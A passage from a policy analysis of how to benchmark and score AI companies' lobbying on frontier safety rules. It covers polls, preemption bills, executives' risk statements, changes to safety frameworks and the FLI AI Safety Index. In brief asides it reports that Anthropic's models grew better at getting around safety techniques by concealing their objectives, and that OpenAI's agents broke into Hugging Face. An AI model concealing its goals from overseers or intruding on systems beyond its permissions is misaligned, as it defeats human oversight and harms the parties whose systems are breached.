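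The AP-NORC results come from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and the Fox results come from Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports the Annenberg figure, which includes 53 percent of Republicans. So polls also pass the acceptance test for the broad claim that government should do more. A company that tells legislators the public doesn't want AI regulation is wrong.

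Polls on the pace of AI development cannot settle policy details, such as whether a developer should have 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident. Someone who thinks AI is developing "too fast" might want outside audits, a pause in training, or just fewer chatbots in schools. Lau and colleagues report that an NBC exit poll after the November elections found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on more than half of voters' choices. That majority could include both people worried about electricity bills and people worried about human extinction.

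Polls on preemption itself are more specific, but they have problems of wording and sponsorship. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports a YouGov survey in which 57 percent opposed blocking state AI regulation through the annual defence bill, 19 percent supported it and 24 percent took neither side. Among Trump voters, 43 percent were opposed, 25 percent in favour and 32 percent unsure. The Institute campaigns against preemption, and its word "overwhelmingly" overstates the opposition among Trump voters. Some respondents may also have objected to putting AI rules in a defence bill, whatever they thought of preemption.

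A Tavern Research poll of 2,257 likely voters has a similar problem. Demand Progress, which also campaigns against preemption, commissioned it. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 56 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to work to block the Republican policy of preventing states from regulating AI. If the poll used that wording, the answers partly measure what respondents think of Republicans.

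The result could change a good deal with the question. Consider two invented versions:

- "Should Congress stop states from passing their own laws on AI safety?"
- "Should the largest AI companies follow one strict national safety law instead of 50 different state laws?"

The same person could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second. Both real polls date from late 2025, before the FRONTIER Act existed, so neither measured what people think of its exchange of state rules for federal ones.

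Fox News asked who should bear "a great deal of responsibility" for addressing AI. Fifty-four percent of respondents said the tech industry, 51 percent the federal government and 39 percent state governments. The figures add up to more than 100 percent, so many respondents assigned that much responsibility to more than one of the three. The answers therefore don't show that people wanted Washington to stop the states from acting, though a lobbyist could use them to argue for a federal standard. The sampling error is 3 points, so the poll also can't establish whether the industry or the federal government had more support.

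Even with better questions, a poll could establish what voters want from a law, but not whether the law would make a catastrophe less likely. InfluenceMap doesn't use public support for carbon taxes to score companies.

### Federal preemption under five benchmarks

Companies' support for federal preemption is a good test for all these candidate benchmarks because critics often treat it as proof of bad faith. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, did so in a talk to AI researchers before the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to a transcript in *The White House AI Action Plan*, he said the companies' warnings about a "fragmented regulatory environment" were code for states taking their own action. He wanted people in the field to be quicker to call out hypocrisy.

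The industry's public argument is mainly about cost. The trade association CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, based on CCIA's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These counts cover AI bills of every kind, so they are little help in judging the burden that the few frontier safety laws impose.

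A company can also want a national law without wanting a weak one. Anthropic has backed state transparency bills while calling for a federal standard, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*. The table therefore separates three versions of preemption: the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025; the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which sets a ceiling on state rules; and Trahan's outline of November 2026, which sets a floor.

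| Benchmark | Supports the 2025 freeze | Supports the July 2026 bill | Supports the November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal executive policy | Good | Mixed | Bad |
| State law | Bad | Mixed | Good |
| EU rules | Bad, by analogy | Good, by analogy | Mixed, by analogy |
| Voluntary pledges | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Polls | Bad | No verdict | No verdict |

Judged against federal executive policy, the freeze does well because the administration has repeatedly tried to get rid of state AI laws. In its March 2026 framework, the administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The July bill would create a national standard, but it would also allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend dangerous models, which is hard to call minimally burdensome. The November outline leaves in place the stricter state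 laws, which the White House most wants to remove.

Judged by state law, the freeze is bad because it would have stopped states from enforcing their own rules and put nothing in their place. The July bill is harder to judge because it keeps much of what California, New York and Illinois require and adds emergency powers that those states lack, but would stop them from imposing new duties in the areas it covers. Fiefia opposes broad preemption but thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia also objected to a three-year preemption period as "a lifetime in AI". The November outline is good by this benchmark because states could keep protecting their residents more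 strictly than Congress does.

This row rests on an analogy, because EU rules were not written to settle how the United States divides power between federal and state governments. The AI Act applies directly in every member state and, according to its first recital, prevents member states from restricting AI further unless the Act explicitly allows it. This is close to ceiling preemption combined with binding duties. The July bill also combines the two, while the freeze had only the ceiling. The November outline keeps the duties but gives up uniformity across states.

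The Accord's sentence about codifying its steps does not specify whether Congress or a state should do it, and the other three pledges were not about American federalism.

Polls count against the freeze because the Institute for Family Studies found that opponents of a similar proposal outnumbered supporters three to one. The other two cells will stay empty until pollsters ask about preemption combined with federal duties.

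On LobbyMap's scale, a company that supported the 2025 freeze might get +2 under federal executive policy, -2 under state law and -2 under polls. With equal weights, the average is:

(2 - 2 - 2) / 3 = -0.67, or about 33 out of 100

The company would score 50 if the scorer left out the polls, 100 if the scorer used only federal policy, and 0 if the scorer used only state law. Together with the score that includes the polls, that makes four scores for the same act of lobbying, and the company's defenders and critics would each have an official source to cite.

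### A list that several sources share

A more promising approach is to look for measures that appear in several sources. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, has said that large developers and safety advocates both already support disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. Adding incident reporting and whistleblower protection gives a short list.

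| Measure | Where it appears | Where support is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | California, New York and Illinois laws; Utah's HB 286; both federal texts of 2026; Seoul commitments | The White House Accord has internal controls only |
| Incident reports to government | The same state laws and bill; both federal texts; EU AI Act | Deadlines differ; the Accord has reports to the board |
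| Whistleblower protection | California's law; Utah's HB 286; the June federal draft | Trahan's summary of the July bill lists no such section |
| Outside testing or audits | Illinois law; both federal texts; the Accord | Some auditors check compliance, others judge the risk itself |

The duties in the June draft match a summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An analyst could use this list to score some positions quite confidently, for example by giving a bad mark to a company that lobbies to delete incident reporting from a bill. There is no clear mark for a company that asks for a reporting deadline of 15 days instead of 72 hours, because governments disagree about the deadline.

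The list also helps in judging positions on preemption. The 2025 freeze fails by this standard because it would have blocked state versions of these measures without a federal replacement. Support for the July bill does fairly well, since the bill contains three of the four measures and its preemption clause does not mention whistleblower protection. The list doesn't help in choosing between the July bill and the November outline, because both contain most of the list and the dispute is over whether states may go beyond it.

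The agreement behind the list is probably less impressive than it looks, because the legislatures don't seem to have reached it independently. Hendrix notes that the three state laws closely resemble one another and that lawyers at DLA Piper think the June draft drew on them. The developers' support is also uncertain. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the July bill, but none was a frontier AI company.

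A benchmark of measures that all sides support has another problem if companies count as one of the sides. A company could remove a measure from the list by opposing it firmly enough, and its opposition would then not count against it. A scorer can avoid this by considering only the views of governments, independent experts and the public, but companies will find the resulting list easier to reject.

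The remaining measures are mostly ways of finding out what developers are doing. They don't include a limit on risk, liability for harm or a slower pace of development, which many of the people most worried about catastrophe want. They also leave out protection for workers, although the AP-NORC poll found that Americans want the government to give it about as much priority as keeping AI under human control. A company could get full marks by supporting everything on the list and still lobby to remove the July bill's emergency power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

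## Can a company's own statements about risk serve as the benchmark?

If a company warned the public that its models might kill millions of people, then lobbied to remove the July bill's emergency power to suspend those models, critics would want to judge its lobbying against that warning. This consistency standard appeals to critics who cannot find an accepted outside authority, because the company has supplied the benchmark itself.

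People who disagree about the science can all use a company's own statements about risk as a benchmark. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent can both check whether a company's speech is consistent with its letter to a legislator. The company also cannot dismiss its own statements as a standard invented by outsiders, as Meta could with the EU Code of Practice.

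Developers also know their own systems best. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its public share sale, published in October 2026, that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Outsiders would struggle to establish that on their own. But expertise in AI models gives a developer no special insight into whether an audit law would work.

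### What companies and their leaders have said

The best-known statement is still the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on extinction from May 2023. Its signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Microsoft's chief technology officer and two co-founders of xAI. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign (IT Brew, 2023). The Center kept the text short to make it easier for people to voice concern about severe risks. The signatories agreed that extinction risk should be a "global priority", but the statement includes no policy.

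Some executives have since given numbers. In 2023, Amodei put the risk that AI "will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%", according to Fortune (2023). Two years later he gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has given a figure as high as 20 percent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave no number. He called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was optimistic about avoiding the worst.

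These figures are less comparable than they look. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Amodei's estimate may have risen between 2023 and 2025, or he may have been estimating the chance of a different outcome. "Really, really badly" could include many outcomes short of extinction.

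Other leaders dismiss the danger. LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence was about "creating God", and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. Mensch's view concerns how capable AI will become, but even a less capable model might help someone build a weapon.

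Mistral also has its own warning about risk. When the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade in July 2026, the company complained of a "handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. If Mistral lobbied against a rule that favoured closed models over open ones, it would be acting on that concern.

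### Whose belief is it?

Executives and staff often speak for themselves rather than for their company. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. He also wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His "we" might mean Anthropic, his team or AI researchers in general. A critic who wants to use the sentence against Anthropic's lobbyists has to assume he meant Anthropic.

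People also change jobs. Mustafa Suleyman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk as head of Inflection AI and now runs AI at Microsoft, but hiring him did not commit Microsoft to his view. The reverse problem arises with LeCun and Mensch, because Meta and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, which treat severe risks from frontier models as a real possibility. A critic could cite those signatures against either company, whatever LeCun or Mensch had said.

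A securities filing is a more deliberate statement than an interview, since a company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. Anthropic's filing has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the filing, Anthropic reports that people, including some "within our organization", are concerned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but it does not give this as the company's own estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

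Companies also have a reason to list every conceivable risk, because a warning in the prospectus helps to protect them if the risk occurs. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that harm its business. The filing can support both a critic's claim that Anthropic takes catastrophe seriously and an investor's argument that strict regulation would be bad for the shares.

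Critics need to treat executives' donations the same way they treat executives' statements. Fortune (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports industry-friendly AI policies. If Altman's signature on the extinction statement counts as OpenAI's belief, it is hard to see why Brockman's donations should count as purely private. OpenAI's defenders have the same problem if they cite the signature as evidence of the company's concern but call the donations a personal matter.

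InfluenceMap weights statements by senior managers more heavily than most other evidence. To judge what a company believes about risk, a scorer could start with documents the company has formally adopted, then use what its chief executive tells a legislature, and treat remarks by other staff as background. This would exclude some of the most quotable material, including Hubinger's post.

### From a belief to a bill

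Once a critic has established from a formal document that a company thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, the case for regulation can seem obvious. In *Generative Influence*, a lobbying study by the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) cite the 2023 statement and write that regulating a "potentially extinction-inducing technology" would seem like "a no-brainer". They blame a surge in mostly corporate lobbyists for the absence of meaningful federal regulation. They counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

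The count covers anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, on any side, so it cannot show how many worked against safety rules. The no-brainer also concerns regulation in general. To get from the company's belief to a particular bill, the critic needs three more premises:

- The bill would reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost.
- Developers outside the bill's reach would not take the lead and cancel out the gain.
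- The bill would not displace or delay a better one.

A company can sincerely reject any of these, and a higher estimate of the danger doesn't help the critic much. If Amodei's figure were 50 percent instead of 25, that would strengthen the case only for bills that work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) paraphrases Amodei as warning in January 2026 of civilisation-level damage unless there was smart, speedy intervention. Someone can agree with that and still oppose almost any bill on the grounds that it isn't smart.

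The premise about competitors deserves the most suspicion, because companies use it to justify so much. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School says that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a "race to more autonomous AI" even though it admits that its safety work may not keep up. The usual defence, that others would race anyway, is a reason not to stop alone, but a law that binds every large developer in the country would also restrain most of the rivals the company says it is worried about. To oppose such a law on these grounds, the company would have to cite foreign competitors, which is a much stronger argument against a ban on training than against a duty to report incidents.

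A statement about risk still supports some conclusions without these premises. A company whose chief executive gives catastrophe a one-in-four chance cannot honestly oppose a bill on the ground that the danger is imaginary, or pay a trade association to do so. Opposing one bill may reflect a reasonable objection to its text, but that explanation becomes hard to believe if a company that warns of catastrophe opposes bill after bill over several years and never proposes an alternative.

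### The penalty for candour

The standard has a worse defect than these gaps in the argument. In a simple version of it, a scorer assumes that anyone who admits a catastrophic risk should want strong rules.

| | Opposes all safety rules | Backs only modest safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Denies catastrophic risk** | Consistent | Consistent: does more than its beliefs require |
| **Admits catastrophic risk** | Inconsistent | Inconsistent: the rules look too weak for the danger |

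In every row, a company that admits the risk fails unless it supports much stronger rules than most legislatures are considering. The standard was intended to judge lobbying, but it penalises candour. Under the shared list of disclosure, reporting and audit measures, by contrast, the company that backs modest rules would rate higher than the one that opposes everything, regardless of what either had said about extinction.

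Companies already have plenty of reasons to say less about risk. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Amodei has had to deny wanting to control the industry, and told an interviewer that he gets "very angry when people call me a doomer", according to Fortune (2025). By March 2025, the leading companies had stopped "begging for regulation and warning of dangers" and were talking about growth and competition with China, according to Axios (2025). A company that dropped its warnings and its requests for regulation together would have made its lobbying more consistent with its statements about risk.

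Companies can also face pressure to talk less about risk for reasons other than avoiding criticism. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called some of the public conversation about AI "not necessarily responsible" in April 2026. The week before, a man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and authorities found a manifesto warning of human extinction. Lehane wanted the industry to explain AI's benefits better. That may be sensible advice, but a company that follows it will also give critics fewer warnings to quote.

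A scorer can reduce the problem by recording "no verdict", rather than a passing grade, for a company that denies the risk and opposes rules. The state disclosure laws also help because they make large developers say something about risk in a published safety framework, though a framework can be much drier than an executive's speeches.

### Inconsistency and hypocrisy

Critics who find an inconsistency usually want to call it hypocrisy, which is a more serious charge. The political theorist Judith Shklar observed in *Ordinary Vices* (1984) that it is easier to expose an opponent's hypocrisy than to show that their political convictions are wrong. This is largely why the accusation is popular in AI policy, where few people can show that a particular bill would have reduced the risk.

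Philosophers disagree about what makes hypocrisy wrong. R. Jay Wallace, in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), focuses on people who blame others for faults they excuse in themselves, and so treat their own interests as more important. On this account, a company acts hypocritically if it condemns its rivals as reckless while lobbying for an exemption for itself, but not merely by warning about its own products.

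*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of bad behaviour falsely signals that they behave well themselves. In the paper's experiments, participants judged "honest hypocrites", who admitted to doing what they condemned, much less harshly. The experiments concerned individuals, so they should be applied to companies with care, but they suggest that critics would do better to ask whether a company's warnings led legislators or the public to expect it to support regulation that its lobbyists were opposing. A company that openly says its technology is dangerous and that it will oppose bills it thinks are useless may be wrong about the bills, but it has not misled anyone about its lobbying.

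Management researchers tend to be more forgiving of inconsistency. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), Nils Brunsson argued that organisations face conflicting demands and often satisfy some with talk and others with action. Anthropic has to reassure safety researchers who might resign, investors who want growth and a government that has called it a national security risk. These competing demands make inconsistent statements unsurprising, though they don't excuse them.

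In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue that a company can help bring about change by announcing ideals it does not yet meet, because employees and outsiders can then press it to live up to them. If critics punish every gap between talk and action, companies will announce only what they have already achieved. Experiments in *Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) suggest that this worry is realistic. Consumers saw more hypocrisy when a company stated its principles before contradicting them than when it stated them afterwards.

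The danger is that a company can profess an aspiration for decades without acting on it. A critic can only tell whether the company is making progress by checking over time whether the gap between its words and its actions is closing, and that requires statements more specific than "AI is risky".

### What the company has asked for

A company's policy request is a much firmer benchmark than its risk estimate because the company has already said what should be done about the risk. OpenAI's record is the most instructive.

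Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that he also proposed requiring tests before release. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict deployment, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

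Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025. This time he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew (2025), which notes that a different party was now in power. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, writes that Altman and executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach.

The two positions are not strictly contradictory. A government can license a developer without approving each model, much as it licenses pilots without approving each flight, and it can require tests without deciding whether the results are good enough. But an agency that can withdraw a licence for breaking safety standards is far from hands-off. Altman's 2023 testimony shows that he considered licensing workable and worthwhile at the time, so critics could fairly ask him in 2025 what had changed. It does not show that he was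 insincere in 2023, or that OpenAI had to support every later licensing bill.

In September 2026, Altman recalled that after his first testimony he had expected Congress to set a "basic framework". Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) quotes him explaining that Congress hadn't done so because people find it hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. His advice to the Senate in 2025 is unlikely to have made Congress act sooner.

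By then OpenAI was changing course. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) supported the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and wanted a comprehensive federal framework that would preempt state laws on the same risks. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills that were awaiting the governor's decision:

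- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors.
- SB 1119 would protect children who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864 would make suppliers of synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI "did not endorse" some of these bills in the past and said that a recent jump in capabilities had led it to reconsider. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* goes further, reporting that the company had lobbied against some of them. A careful scorer would want to see the letters, because a company can decline to endorse a bill without lobbying against it.

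Critics can treat the reversal as opportunism because it came weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, when Congress was already discussing new rules. But AI capabilities had also changed, and OpenAI's June agenda had listed willingness to update its positions among the company's principles. A consistency standard that penalised every change would count OpenAI's September 2026 position against it for departing from its May 2025 position, even though the new position was closer to what the company had asked for in 2023. It makes more sense to check whether the company announced the change, gave a reason and then lobbied accordingly.

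Lehane's post will be a demanding benchmark if OpenAI keeps to its wording. Lehane promises that OpenAI will support serious proposals that "materially raise the safety bar", even if it would have designed them differently, so disliking a federal bill's drafting is no longer enough reason for OpenAI to oppose it. The endorsements are even more useful. If OpenAI had privately asked the governor to veto SB 813 after endorsing it, a critic could call that a contradiction without any theory of how third-party assessment reduces catastrophic risk.

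The post also leaves OpenAI room to oppose a strict bill for reaching too far, because the company wants federal rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to become "open-weights policy by another name". A request can also be consistent with the post without being public-spirited. Axios notes that some regulation could benefit the leading companies by making it harder for smaller competitors to keep up.

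### What the company has promised to do itself

Safety frameworks are attractive as a benchmark because they describe specifically what a developer will do about its own models. If a company publishes an incident-response procedure and follows it, its lobbyists cannot credibly tell a legislator that such procedures are impossible. The lobbyists can still argue that the state shouldn't require them, or that a smaller company couldn't afford them.

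A company can rewrite the document it is being judged against. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". According to Axios, several of these reviewers are prominent advocates of action on catastrophic risk, so their harsh tone is unsurprising, but the changes to the pledges are on record.

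Anthropic's case has attracted the most attention because its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was for years the best-known promise of this kind. The 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also turned some of what Anthropic had promised to do by itself into recommendations for the whole industry.

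This was a real retreat, and the Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic to reverse it. A scorer would find a broken promise when judging Anthropic's conduct by the 2023 text, but might find none under the 2026 text. InfluenceMap's rule of keeping to the original ambition would favour the older version. But if a company's first promise binds it forever, the next company will make a vaguer one, as Christensen and colleagues feared. It seems fairer to judge each decision by the version in force at the time and to record the weakening as a separate fact against the company. Written promises also don't fully predict behaviour, since Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, nine months after it gave up the general commitment.

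The new version may be the better benchmark for judging lobbying. A promise to pause unilaterally implied little about what the law should require of everyone. When Anthropic recommends a safeguard for the whole industry and explains that adopting it alone would put it at too great a disadvantage, it gives a reason to want a rule that also binds its competitors. If Congress then considered a bill requiring that safeguard of every large developer, Anthropic could still object that the bill did not reach China or that the agency in charge was incompetent. But it could no longer object that the safeguard would put it at a disadvantage to American rivals, because the bill would bind them too.

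## How do existing scorecards grade AI companies' policy work?

Investors who want to know how an oil company lobbies on climate policy can look up its LobbyMap score. The closest equivalent for AI, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, has no separate grade for lobbying. Its reviewers judge policy work together with nine other subjects, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. Other researchers have recorded companies' policy positions without grading them, or have graded companies on something else.

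### How the index produces a grade

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and was still listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page at the start of December. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. They grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and sent it to seven outside experts.

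Reviewers gave each company one letter grade per domain, though not all of them graded every domain. The Institute set no fixed weights, so the reviewers decided how much each indicator mattered. The Institute then averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

"Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations" is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, it would count for a tenth of that domain and a sixtieth of the overall score:

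1/10 × 1/6 = 1/60

An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, so raising a company's lobbying grade from F to A would add only about 0.07 to its overall score. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so with equal weights it would still come first if the two companies exchanged lobbying records.

Small differences do matter near a grade boundary. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 points needed for a C+, and the Institute gives the company a C in its table but a C+ in its text. A reviewer who cares a lot about lobbying could also have based half of the domain grade on it. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer did.

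| Company | Information Sharing | Overall | Policy record in the Institute's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | Endorsed California's SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315 |
| OpenAI | B- | C | Opposed SB 1047; supported federal preemption; endorsed SB 315 |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C | Opposed SB 1047; trade groups opposed SB 53 and SB 315 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Lobbied against SB 1047; supported federal preemption; a trade group opposed SB 315 |
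| Z.ai | D | D- | None listed |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D- | Helped draft China's binding standard for labelling AI content |
| xAI | D | F | Elon Musk supported SB 1047; otherwise no public stance |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | Helped draft a voluntary Chinese security standard |
| Mistral | D- | F | Chief executive called the EU AI Act "workable" |

The domain grades are a poor guide to lobbying. Google DeepMind got a B- although it opposed SB 1047 and reviewers found it "largely uncooperative on policy". xAI got a D although Musk had supported the bill. Other indicators probably explain most of the difference, since Google DeepMind answered the Institute's survey and filed a report on its safety practices under a G7 scheme, while xAI did neither. Those indicators are sensible for grading information sharing, but a reader who took the grades as a ranking of lobbying would conclude that Google's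 policy work was much better than xAI's.

The evidence on xAI also leaves out its lawsuit over Colorado's AI Act. The Institute may not have counted the law as a safety regulation, but suing a state over an AI law is a public stance on state regulation.

### Support for stronger rules

The reviewers received a scale describing what each grade means. The scale for Information Sharing covers disclosure and cooperation with outside evaluators as well as policy. These are the parts about policy and public messaging:

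| Grade | Wording in the Institute's scale |
|---|---|
| A | "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards" |
| B | "publicly supports most safety initiatives while maintaining some self-interest" |
| C | "adopts mixed or neutral positions on safety regulation" |
| D | "messaging downplays risks or discourages stronger oversight" |
| F | "messaging actively undermines safety regulation or misleads the public on risk" |

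The implicit benchmark is support for stronger rules. A company scores higher for asking for more regulation and lower for resisting it, whatever the quality of the bill. The Institute says the indicator can show which firms want to raise the bar for "sensible protections", but the scale gives reviewers no way to decide which protections are sensible. An AI company with a sound objection to a badly drafted bill therefore depends on the reviewers agreeing with it. LobbyMap's scale also runs from support to opposition, but InfluenceMap first checks whether a proposal clearly conflicts with the IPCC's findings.

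Whether a standard counts as "stronger" also depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic supports disclosure bills, which are stronger than having no law but fairly weak compared with a licensing system. The scale doesn't specify which comparison to make, so two reviewers could give Anthropic different grades without disagreeing about anything it did.

The Institute gave reviewers summaries of relevant provisions in the EU Code of Practice and in the California, New York and Illinois laws, but told them to use these as context and not as a rubric. This is fair to companies that the laws don't bind, and it avoids treating whatever a legislature could pass as the right answer. It also means each reviewer has to rely on their own view of which rules deserve support.

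One clear advantage of the scale over a pure consistency standard is that a company cannot protect its grade by denying that AI is dangerous, because messaging that "downplays risks" earns a D. But this is an advantage only if the risk is real, which companies like Mistral dispute.

The scale puts both misleading the public and opposing a bill under F, though they are different kinds of fault. The Institute also criticises Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI because their leaders' public messaging doesn't match the companies' commercial conduct and legislative stance. The index therefore judges companies' conduct and consistency as well as their support for stronger rules. A company with a D could be lobbying for weak laws, playing down the danger or disclosing very little, and the grade doesn't show which.

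### A campaigner as the grader

The Institute campaigns for AI regulation as well as grading companies. When the Winter 2025 edition came out, the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said American AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards", according to The American Bazaar.

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators measure cooperation with the Institute's own projects: whether the company answered the survey, and whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, the call for a ban that the Institute organised in 2025. Six Anthropic employees, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI had signed the statement, but none of those companies' leaders had. A company that wants strict regulation of superintelligence, but not a ban, scores badly on this indicator because it disagrees with the organisation that runs the index.

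The practical effect was probably small. Z.ai got a D for the domain even though its chief executive signed the Statement and the company answered the survey.

Some of the reviewers have taken sides too. Stuart Russell supported SB 1047, and Sneha Revanur founded the campaign group Encode. The Institute chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and campaigning for a bill is not a financial conflict. But someone who called SB 1047 the bare minimum, as Russell did, is unlikely to give a company much credit for opposing it thoughtfully. The Institute doesn't disclose which reviewers graded Information Sharing, so the reviewers' positions may not have affected the result.

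The Institute defends its method mainly as a way of using expert judgement. Its staff apply the same search rules to every company, and its reviewers grade against absolute standards, so all nine companies could get an A. It keeps most indicators the same between editions, which makes it easier to see whether a company is improving. It concedes that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments" and that letting them set the weights makes the grades less consistent.

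The scorecard's best defence is that it publishes its evidence. Anyone who thinks Google DeepMind deserved a C can read the same entries as the reviewers and argue for one. But the evidence is mostly what companies have chosen to make public, and the Institute has to assume that their official reports are true. This is a bigger problem for lobbying than for most other indicators, because a company can publicly support a bill and criticise it in a private meeting.

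### Scoring without judging policy

Scorers can avoid deciding which laws are good by grading companies on whether they keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed 16 companies that had signed the Biden administration's commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent. The average was 53 percent, and Apple scored lowest at 13 percent.

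None of the 30 indicators covers lobbying, so OpenAI's score of 83 percent is not evidence that it lobbied responsibly. OpenAI got credit for having outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, in a year when it opposed SB 1047's requirement for third-party evaluations.

The study also shows how hard it is to score even a written promise. Two scorers worked independently and agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or 76 percent. If both had awarded points at random, at the final average rate of 53 percent, they would still have agreed about half the time:

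0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50

The scorers agreed much more often than they would have by chance, but they still disagreed on almost a quarter of the judgements, despite having the exact text and only two possible answers. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to vague wording and to differences in how much detail companies publish. They settled the disagreements by discussion. The Institute's reviewers had to make much broader judgements, but it publishes no figure for how often they agreed.

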